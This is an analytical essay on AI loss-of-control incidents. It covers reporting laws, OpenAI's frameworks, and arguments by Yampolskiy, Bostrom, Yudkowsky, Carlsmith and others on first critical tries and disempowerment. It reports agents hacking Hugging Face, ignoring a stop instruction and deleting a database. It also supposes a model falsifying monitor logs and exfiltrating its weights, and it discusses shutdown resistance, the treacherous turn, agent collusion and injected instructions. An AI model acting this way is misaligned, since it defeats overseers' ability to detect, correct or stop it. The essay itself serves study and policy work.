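Such episodes may be common. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

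### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version set its threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four categories almost word for word.

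The main difference is the deadline. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone its report simply by keeping its investigation open. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also excludes falls in share prices from the $1 billion of damage, so a minor failure is not classified as a catastrophe just because share prices fell.

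A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is under 0.2% of that revenue even for the smallest of these companies. The penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to report something that would seriously damage its reputation.

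### Two definitions of loss of control

SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, and definitions elsewhere differ on recoverability. The EU's Code of Practice describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same wording. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control.

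The Hugging Face attack meets the first definition but not the second. While the models were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wasn't reliably directing them and couldn't be relied on to stop them, because it didn't know what they were doing. But there was a clear path to regaining control. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences, and OpenAI could still shut the models down. Stix and colleagues would presumably call the attack a deviation, the mildest of their three degrees of loss of control.

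The choice of definition can completely change the count of incidents. The 80 or more cases in California's lawsuit roughly fit the first definition of loss of control, but presumably none fits the second, unless some of those agents are still running where nobody can stop them.

For incident reporting, the Code's definition is more useful because it includes failures that people can still study and correct. Its weakness is that "reliably" sets no minimum rate or severity. When the Cursor coding agent acknowledged an instruction to run nothing and then ran more commands, its user had arguably lost reliable control, but a regulator wouldn't want a report every time that happens. The stricter definition describes the outcome people most want to prevent, but it would be nearly useless as a reporting trigger because by the time it applied, a report might not help anyone regain control.

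### OpenAI's five criteria and two severity thresholds

Company policies apply before an incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) decides which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. A capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test for the capability.
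- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The last criterion concerns recoverability. People have no time to react to an instantaneous harm and cannot undo an irremediable one, so safeguards against both have to be in place beforehand. If a harm builds up slowly and people can correct it, a company can reasonably rely more on monitoring after release. OpenAI's newer framework suggests this approach for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections.

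The "measurable" criterion works against the last criterion. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts other capabilities in a second group for further research because they don't yet meet all five criteria. These include a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards and its ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. Such abilities directly threaten people's chances of recovering from a failure, but they get less formal treatment, partly because researchers understand them less well. However, if a model is dangerous enough in a tracked area and testers find that it can undermine safeguards, the case for its safety must hold up despite that ability.

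OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). This framework has a much lower severity threshold than the older one. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which are California's figures. A failure that killed 500 people would be ten times the death threshold but still below the "thousands" in the older framework.

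The lower threshold satisfies regulators, while OpenAI says it set the higher one so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The risk is that employees will treat a failure that kills several hundred people as mainly a matter of legal compliance.

The newer framework also has three tiers for loss of control, based on what a model can do. A model in tier 2 can reliably evade several methods of detection. A model in tier 3 outperforms top human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they cover risks related to self-improvement.

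### Halting development at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, so OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for the Critical level when it published the framework, but it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

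The rule first became relevant with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, but let the rest continue.

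OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

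OpenAI therefore doesn't appear to have halted all development of Astra at any point. That may be consistent with its rule, which applies only from when a model reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides both when a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate, so it can end a halt by writing a standard and approving it. The pauses did delay OpenAI, though it made them partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

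Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than to harm that has already occurred. OpenAI's formal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. All three companies have made it easier to continue past a threshold. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

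### One failure under each rule

Suppose a developer uses a frontier model internally. The model falsifies the logs that its monitors rely on and copies its weights to outside servers that nobody can locate. The developer discovers this the next day, before anyone is harmed. A month later, the copy attacks several hospitals' computers and 60 patients die.

| Rule or definition | When the developer discovers the copy | After the 60 deaths |
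| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | Report within 10 days, but only if the system is high-risk and the duty applies by then |
| EU Code of Practice | Report within 5 days | Report within 10 days |
| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
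| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same condition, within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards must account for the behaviour if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area; development halts only at Critical | Below the threshold for severe harm |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Investigation, and evidence for tier 2 or 3 | Above the threshold of 50 deaths |
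| Loss of control, Code of Practice | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control, International AI Safety Report | Probably, since nobody can find the copy | Probably |

The result in California and New York depends on the falsified logs. If the model had used a connection the developer forgot to block, there would have been no deception, and neither state would have required a report before the hospital attack. The developer would have been no more likely to retrieve the copy.

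A report would be most useful in the month before the attack, when hospitals could strengthen their defences, cloud companies could search for the copy, and other developers could check for the same weakness. The Code of Practice handles this case best because it treats the theft of weights as an incident in itself.

### Harm that nobody could report afterwards

A rule that requires reports after harm has occurred works when people survive the harm and can use the report to prevent it from happening again. In the worst cases, such as human extinction, nobody would be left to file or read a report. A less extreme failure could still disable the developer or the government office that handles reports. For these failures, the only useful reports are about earlier, smaller events, many of which may hurt nobody.

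Suppose each loss of control has a 1% chance of injuring someone, independently of the others. After 80 of them, there is about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) that nobody has been injured, in which case a regulator that receives only injury reports would have heard about none of them. A regulator that receives a report on every loss of control would have heard about all 80, and could see whether they were becoming more frequent or harder to stop.

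SB 53 partly fills this gap. Besides the deception category, it requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries contain the developer's own conclusions, so they are a poor substitute for descriptions of what went wrong.

With a lower threshold, a vague definition could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, and developers might look less hard for failures if they had to report each one. Neither problem seems serious enough to justify waiting for injuries before requiring a report. Even if a company reported 80 losses of control in a year, that would be fewer than two a week, and California already keeps reports confidential. A reasonable rule would cover any unauthorised escape from a test environment, any theft of weights and any successful attempt to disable monitoring,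 whether or not it caused harm.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require a "kill switch" for emergencies. A bill he vetoed in 2024 included a kill switch requirement.

The agencies' report, published on 16 November, proposes an emergency shutdown power that doesn't depend on past harm. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the model would stay off in the meantime. Independent organisations with access to the models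 would test them continuously and send their findings to the state. California currently has no such power, and the proposal needs the legislature's approval.

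## The argument that a superintelligent system's failure allows no second attempt

An emergency order to halt a model works only if the developer can still halt it. Several researchers argue that nobody could halt a superintelligent system that had escaped control, so people would never get to correct its first serious failure. Roman Yampolskiy made this argument briefly in the 2016 paper that contains his timeline of AI failures. Nick Bostrom has explained in more detail how people would lose the chance to recover, as have Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

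### Yampolskiy's argument step by step

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker contrast AI safety with cybersecurity. Their argument has five steps:

1. When a cybersecurity system fails, the damage is usually partial and people get another chance.
2. Every security system eventually fails.
3. If the safety mechanism of a superintelligent system fails, everyone may lose everything.
4. AI safety therefore has to aim for zero failures, while cybersecurity only has to reduce the number of successful attacks.
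5. Since every security system fails, nobody can reach zero failures.

Yampolskiy concludes that no option is both permanent and completely safe. He thinks that confining a system would only delay the problem and that a ban on general AI wouldn't work. He suggests relying on narrow systems, which he expects to provide most of the benefits. He later repeated this argument in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

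The claim about cybersecurity is empirical and mostly true. A typical breach exposes some data or costs some money, and the victim fixes the weakness and carries on.

The claim that every security system eventually fails is harder to assess. Yampolskiy calls it the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", but he supports it with examples rather than a proof. People have forged signatures, picked locks, escaped from the most secure prisons and hijacked aircraft. If a system hasn't failed yet, he writes, "just wait longer". No evidence could refute this claim, which was also the problem with his prediction that every AI will eventually fail at its task.

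Some safeguards have a good record so far. In a paper published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), Nancy Leveson describes the simple mechanical devices that keep nuclear bombs from detonating by accident. Such bombs have been in serious accidents, including at Thule in Greenland and Palomares in Spain, but none of these accidents led to a nuclear explosion.

Even if every safeguard eventually fails, it matters when. Yampolskiy's theorem applies equally to a safeguard with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year and to one with a 10% chance. Both will almost certainly fail eventually, but the first has only about a 1% chance of failing within a century, while the second is nearly certain to fail in that time.

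The claim that a failure could lead to total loss is partly a prediction and partly a definition. Yampolskiy calls the outcome binary because people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they don't. That is true by definition, but it doesn't imply that every lapse in a safety mechanism leads to total loss. Suppose there are ten lapses a year and one in 1,000 is beyond recovery. The chance of at least one unrecoverable lapse in a year is then about 1%. If half of the lapses are beyond recovery, the chance is 99.9%.

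The goal of zero failures is also stricter than the argument requires. Aviation regulators, for example, demand only a very low rate of catastrophic failures. Yampolskiy expects people to build at best a "probabilistically safe system". He treats this as a defeat, but whether it is one depends on how likely the system is to fail, which he doesn't estimate.

To justify his pessimism, Yampolskiy would need to show that a lapse is likely to come soon and that most lapses would be final. He gives some reasons to expect an early lapse. Software companies often release nearly finished products to advanced users, who report the bugs, and he points out that this would be a bad idea with a superintelligent system. While AI is at a human level, a person can play its part in tests of a safety mechanism. Beyond that level, he expects that only one test run would be possible.

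Yampolskiy also compares the problem with making a human being safe. Thousands of years of education, law, religion and punishment have not made people completely safe, and he thinks the best anyone can hope for is a level of danger that society can survive. The comparison suggests that society survives because other people usually notice a dangerous person and are strong enough to stop them. The exceptions he mentions are powerful dictators, who enslave people and commit genocide.

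### How a failure could become final

People can recover from a failure only if somebody notices it, can still act, has enough time and overcomes any opposition. The PocketOS deletion met all four conditions, and the coding agent did not hide its mistake or hinder the repair.

| Condition for recovery | Ordinary failing machine | Highly capable system with conflicting goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody notices | May fail silently, but doesn't try to hide it | Could behave well under observation and falsify its records |
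| Somebody can still act | Damages only what it happens to reach | Could copy itself elsewhere, or disable the people and tools needed to stop it |
| There is enough time | May be fast, but usually leaves people time for repairs afterwards | Could prepare slowly, act quickly and keep acting |
| Nobody successfully opposes the repair | Doesn't react to the repair | Could predict the repair and counter it |

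A fast failure can still be recoverable. The PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds, but once it had finished, people could take days over the recovery. They wouldn't have that time if a system kept acting. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) adds that AI systems can learn faster than people can react. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

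Yudkowsky also describes one way a system could leave nobody able to act. It orders custom proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them, which produces microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. This is speculative, since nobody has built such machines. Yudkowsky offers it as a minimum because he assumes a more intelligent system would find something better. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's critical review of his later book with Soares, the reviewer agrees that it would be "game over" if a superintelligence could carry out long-term plans and didn't specifically prefer that people live happily.

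Whether the system opposes recovery is the most important condition, because opposition can remove the other three. Suppose one in ten ordinary accidents goes unnoticed, one in ten leaves nobody able to act, and one in ten leaves too little time. If these problems are independent, all three occur together in one accident in 1,000. A system that opposed recovery could wait until it could cause all three, so they would occur together every time it acted.

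### Why a system might oppose its operators

The argument therefore depends on the system having goals that conflict with those of its operators. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains how such a conflict could arise without hostility, using the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron with water in Disney's *Fantasia*.

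Suppose the broom runs a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Even when the program calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, fetching more water can still raise that probability slightly, so the broom keeps fetching water and floods the room.

The same calculation gives the broom a reason to disable its off switch. If there is a 10% chance that Mickey will switch it off before the cauldron is full, leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of about 0.9, and disabling it gives about 1. Soares borrows a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot that has to fetch milk takes the safer of two routes because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed on the way. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources,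 so Soares expects systems with very different goals to resist shutdown.

An obvious repair is to give the system the same score whether or not somebody presses the off switch. Let *V* be the expected score if nobody presses it, and let the designers award *V* if somebody does. If the probability of a press is *q*, the expected score is

*q* × *V* + (1 − *q*) × *V* = *V*.

The system now gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, since *q* has no effect on the result. But it also loses nothing if the switch stops working, so it would accept an update that deletes the switch's code. Soares wanted a system that operators can switch off, that has no reason to influence their decision, and that keeps the switch working. As of 2017, he knew of no method that achieved all three.

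These results concern programs that maximise a fixed score. Today's language models learn their behaviour in training and don't necessarily maximise anything in use. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares still expects powerful systems to act as if they cared about outcomes, because developers want systems that can reach difficult goals over long periods. He doesn't expect those outcomes to be the ones developers intended, just as natural selection favoured only the spread of genes but produced people who love ice cream and use birth control.

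On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

Boaz Barak, who researches how to give AI systems the goals and behaviour their developers intend (alignment), is more optimistic. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that developers have much more control over their models than parents have over their children. ChatGPT makes mistakes, he notes, but it doesn't reject its intended purpose the way a child might reject the career their parents planned. A commenter on the post replies that developers should first bring known failures close to zero, including models deleting codebases and lying in their written reasoning.

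Barak's evidence shows that developers can shape most of a model's behaviour. But the argument about final failures requires only one serious conflict, in a system able to act on it, and a product can be very useful without being that reliable. However, a deleted codebase is usually a mistake, not a sign of a conflicting goal, so the commenter's examples don't show that such conflicts are common. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman AI.

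### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Operators might not discover by watching a system that its goals conflict with theirs. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which such a system cooperates while it is weak because its operators would shut it down or retrain it if they noticed the conflict. It stops cooperating once it has a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could disempower all humans. It would then prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so Bostrom expects people to get only one chance.

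This would make good behaviour weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has hidden conflicting goals, and it passes 1,000 safety tests. If a system with hidden goals would always pass, the chance is still 20%. But if it would reveal them in 1% of tests, independently each time, its chance of passing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The chance that a system which passed has hidden goals is then only about 1 in 90,000.

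Barak thinks some slips are likely, because Bostrom's scenario requires AI systems to hide their intentions with 100% success when they can't yet do other tasks with 100% success. This objection is strong for systems like today's but weaker for much more capable ones, which may slip far less often. A commenter in the same discussion points out that researchers might then be able to study only the systems that are bad at hiding their intentions, which could differ in important ways from those that are good at it.

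### Yudkowsky's first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. One example is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. The argument doesn't require every security system to fail. A mistake that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it, though people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand.

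Unlike Yampolskiy, who calls every step towards a safe general AI "simply impossible", Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard for success, accepting a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could carry out a task important enough to justify the risk.

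He thinks building only weak systems is not a safe way to avoid the critical try, because somebody else will build a strong one. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He does not explain how he derived these figures, which matter a lot because leading developers with a head start of decades could do far more research before taking the risk.

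Yudkowsky's main technical reason for pessimism is that developers have to train a system under safe conditions and then use it under dangerous ones. They can't let an unaligned system do something lethal, mark the result as bad and train it again. Some problems may not appear under safe conditions at all. He guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after a system starts deliberately deceiving its developers. He presents this as a guess made in ignorance, so the figure has little weight. The underlying point is sounder, since developers can't test a fix for a problem that nobody has seen or predicted.

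### The gap between Before and After

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sets of conditions "Before", when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "After", when it could kill everyone if it tried and so must never try. They illustrate this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, with a co-worker called Bob who might become dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching him and can still refuse him the job, and he doesn't yet have an army he could order to intimidate parliament.

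Researchers could try to fool an AI system into believing that it can take over, and then train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system that is easy enough to fool. A more capable system that has built a real weapon or escape route, and understands it in detail, is in a noticeably different situation. They object to the proposal that several superintelligences could police each other because this too would have to work the first time, and nobody could test it beforehand under the conditions that matter.

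A system's abilities may carry over to the new conditions better than its goals do. Soares argues for this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and he gave one reason for it in his 2017 talk. A system with a false belief about the world gets worse results by its own standard, so it has a reason to correct the belief. A wrong goal gives it no such reason, because the goal is the standard by which it judges results. This is a good reason not to expect a system to correct its own goals, but it doesn't show that people can't correct them while the system is still weak.

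In the discussion of Barak's post, another commenter objects that new conditions may not differ in any way that matters, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The objection is correct that new conditions alone don't imply failure, but engineers may not know which of their assumptions depend on the old conditions. *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* describes how one such assumption destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket. The onboard computer had to convert the rocket's sideways velocity into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they had decided that the velocity would never get too high for it. This was true of the older Ariane 4 but not of the Ariane 5. The conversion failed, and the rocket swung round and destroyed itself.

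Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case than a general warning about new conditions because they name an assumption that would stop being true, namely that the system would lose if it turned against people. Tests will be misleading if the system behaves well only because it would lose, but good behaviour that has other causes may continue even when the system could win.

They also compare alignment with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail if used to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In *AI as a science*, Soares qualifies the comparison by noting that Newtonian mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so he recommends giving the first powerful AI systems the smallest task that would be sufficient.

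### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares often argue by comparing AI with other kinds of engineering. An essay by the company Mechanize, quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, objects that their book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Comparisons can't establish how an AI system will behave, but they can show why a project leaves little room for error, so it is worth checking which features each project shares with the AI case.

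Soares chose space probes because engineers can correct a probe's software after launch only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections all still work. He thinks a system smarter than its makers would also have some parts that must work the first time. Two NASA probes show that recovery depends on which part fails. When the main antenna of Galileo, the Jupiter probe, got stuck, controllers reprogrammed the probe to send its data slowly through a small backup antenna, according to Discover's *Sky Lights*. Mars Observer stopped communicating on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, and has not been heard from since, according to Nautilus (2025). Even after losing it, NASA could still send other probes to Mars.

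In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares a powerful AI system to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never the many reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned safely. This is a fair objection to using the accidents as evidence of how often difficult engineering fails. It doesn't answer the argument about retries, because engineers could study earlier accidents before they built safer reactors.

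In the computer security comparison, Soares imagines a program with a dozen flaws, none serious under normal use. An intelligent attacker can find all twelve and combine them in a way that would never happen by accident. Soares expects a powerful AI system to search for solutions just as widely, and therefore to reach situations its designers never considered. However, security failures are usually survivable, as Yampolskiy assumes in his own argument.

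| Case | Hard to repair once in use | Intelligent opposition | One failure prevents all later attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space probe | Often | No | No |
| Nuclear reactor | Sometimes | No | No |
| Computer security | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Superintelligent system, if the argument is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the comparisons has all three features, so none can show that a superintelligent system would have them. The comparisons do show that the first two occur in practice and make engineering much harder. The third depends on whether the system could defeat everyone.

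A commenter on *AI as a science* offers the Wright brothers as a counterexample to the idea that control has to come before capability. The brothers first improved their gliders, discovered that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong and collected their own. Once they had a capable glider, they quickly worked out how to steer it. This is good evidence that researchers often need a capable machine before they can learn to control it. But a glider crash can kill only the people on board or nearby, and everyone else can learn from it.

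### Whether there is a sharp line

Barak mainly objects that the book is too "binary". AI capabilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and different skills reach human level at different times. As AI systems improve, so does the AI available to people who defend against them and study how to control them. He therefore expects developers to have more than one chance, and expects accidents and other harmful outcomes long before any system could kill everyone.

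A reply in the discussion defines the gap as the difference between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Alignment methods still have to work on both sides, even if the move from one to the other is gradual. *Contra Collier on IABIED* makes a related point against the critic Clara Collier, who had called a sudden intelligence explosion a key part of the book's case. The review says the book deliberately tells a story about AI systems that can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity.

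A gradual change can still have practical consequences. In a 2016 post for the Future of Life Institute, Soares compares the fuzzy boundary between narrow and general AI to the edge of space. Air thins out gradually with altitude, but aircraft designers still have to account for the lack of it high up.

Barak's point about defenders affects whether and when the first critical try happens. An AI system's ability to take over depends on the defences it faces as well as its own abilities. If better AI also makes people's computers harder to hack and their monitoring harder to evade, a system needs greater capabilities to take over. This could delay the first critical try by years, but it could prevent it permanently only if the defences kept up indefinitely and the AI systems used for defence were trustworthy.

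An attempted takeover might also fail, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim that success is binary. One commenter suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of winning might try anyway if it expects more powerful AI systems to come later. In the other 90% of cases, people would survive and know about the conflict. It is unclear how much they could learn from it, because the attempt would come from a weak or impatient system.

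Barak accepts that AI models may eventually be so integrated into infrastructure that they could cause arbitrary damage, possibly including human extinction, if they all suddenly turned malicious. He expects that people would see many failures of increasing size before then. He thinks that if it still ended badly, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

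## When recovery would stop being possible

Barak expects people to have many chances to learn. To judge whether this is right, we need to know at what point failures stop being recoverable and how much people can learn from the failures before it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the first question in detail in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024).

### What makes an attempt critical

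In Carlsmith's broadest sense, an attempt is critical if it relies on an assumption and the result would be disastrous if the assumption were false. Such attempts are common. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and wouldn't survive to learn from the mistake if it did. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. Carlsmith also imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano that could, in theory, set off an eruption and end humanity. If the evidence makes this extremely unlikely, the lack of a second chance doesn't make the experiment dangerous.

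A failure is much worse if the operators can't try again, but that isn't a reason to think failure is likely. Its likelihood has to be judged from evidence about the AI system, such as how often training produces goals that conflict with the operators' goals.

A substantial risk doesn't always mean that people have to do something difficult to survive. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is faking good behaviour to gain power later. Their training method may never produce such systems, in which case any launch would have been safe. Launching would still be reckless, because the developers don't know whether their method is safe.

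The assumption can also be about what a system can do. If a developer releases a model because tests suggest that it couldn't take over even if it tried, everyone's safety depends on that estimate. A developer that underestimates its model could lose the ability to recover without noticing. Carlsmith adds that passing one critical test safely may only lead to another with a more powerful system.

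### Carlsmith's four cases

Carlsmith mainly studies the first point at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, so people are safe only as long as the systems don't try to take over. He describes four ways to reach that point.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to go wrong | How people might avoid this situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system on its own | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system |
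| Several systems that can coordinate | They all try, and they work together | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and stop them from coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time | Very hard, because blocking communication isn't enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long period | They all seek power, and people fail to contain the earlier ones | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

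The first case covers more than a single running program. Roughly speaking, if all copies of a model work towards the same outcome, Carlsmith counts them as one agent, along with any successors that keep the same goal. Systems from different companies count as separate agents even if their goals happen to be similar.

He thinks people may be able to avoid the first case permanently, and should try to. Avoiding it requires power to stay spread out and defences to keep improving. This would be much harder if one system could copy or improve itself faster than everyone else could respond.

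The usual defence against the first case can create the second. People may need a superintelligent system to defend their computers against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI system to supervise an AI assistant they can't understand. If such systems together hold most of the world's power, people's safety depends on the systems not joining forces. Carlsmith suggests using more tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and technology whose properties people can verify. He also points out that systems that guard each other may be unable to conspire, because they may have no private way to communicate. He considers this an important defence against systems somewhat above human level, but one that is difficult to maintain against much more capable systems.

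Developers have started to measure whether AI agents seek each other out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a hacking test that uses problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack. In 43% of a sample of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. Astra did so in under 4% and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. In another test, a message board contained instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. These results suggest that training can reduce unwanted contact between agents, but OpenAI designed the second test to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI had also seen agents that work for the same user in its coding tool communicate with each other during internal use, and neither test covers such agents.

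In the third case, the systems don't need to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could simultaneously give many of them a better chance of seizing power. One system's visible attempt could also prompt the others to act, perhaps because they expect to share in its success or to lose their own chance if it gets caught.

A shared trigger can make losing control of AI systems far more likely, even if no individual system becomes more likely to seek power. Suppose there are 20 systems, each with a 5% chance of seeking power in a given month, and people lose control if at least ten do so in the same month. If the systems act independently, the chance of losing control is about 1 in 90 million. If a single event sets off all 20 and has a 5% chance of happening that month, the chance is 1 in 20.

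The fourth case gives people more time. If one system escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have contained the first before the second gets going. The average number of systems at large is the rate of escapes multiplied by the time it takes to contain each one. If one system escapes every six months and takes two months to contain, the average is one-third. If one escapes every week and takes six months to contain, the average is 26. Faster containment could therefore prevent the fourth case even if some systems still escaped.

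A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks all four cases start too late. In the commenter's view, the most likely near-term failure is that humans gradually lose meaningful control to increasingly capable AI before any AI system gains a decisive advantage.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system attempting a takeover. In its account, economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers, so they have to keep them reasonably well off. If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens.

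A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to, much as some governments that rely on oil revenue pay little attention to what their citizens want. Human soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that replaced them with machines would lose a check on its power.

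Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions. They may still be richer than today, so economic growth could hide the problem. This would already waste much of humanity's potential. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and this could lead to extinction.

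Recovery becomes harder at each stage, although no single step is final. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again next year. But if young people expect AI to do the work, they stop training for it, and after a generation there may be few accountants left to hire. A company that went back to human accountants would also have higher costs than competitors that kept using AI.

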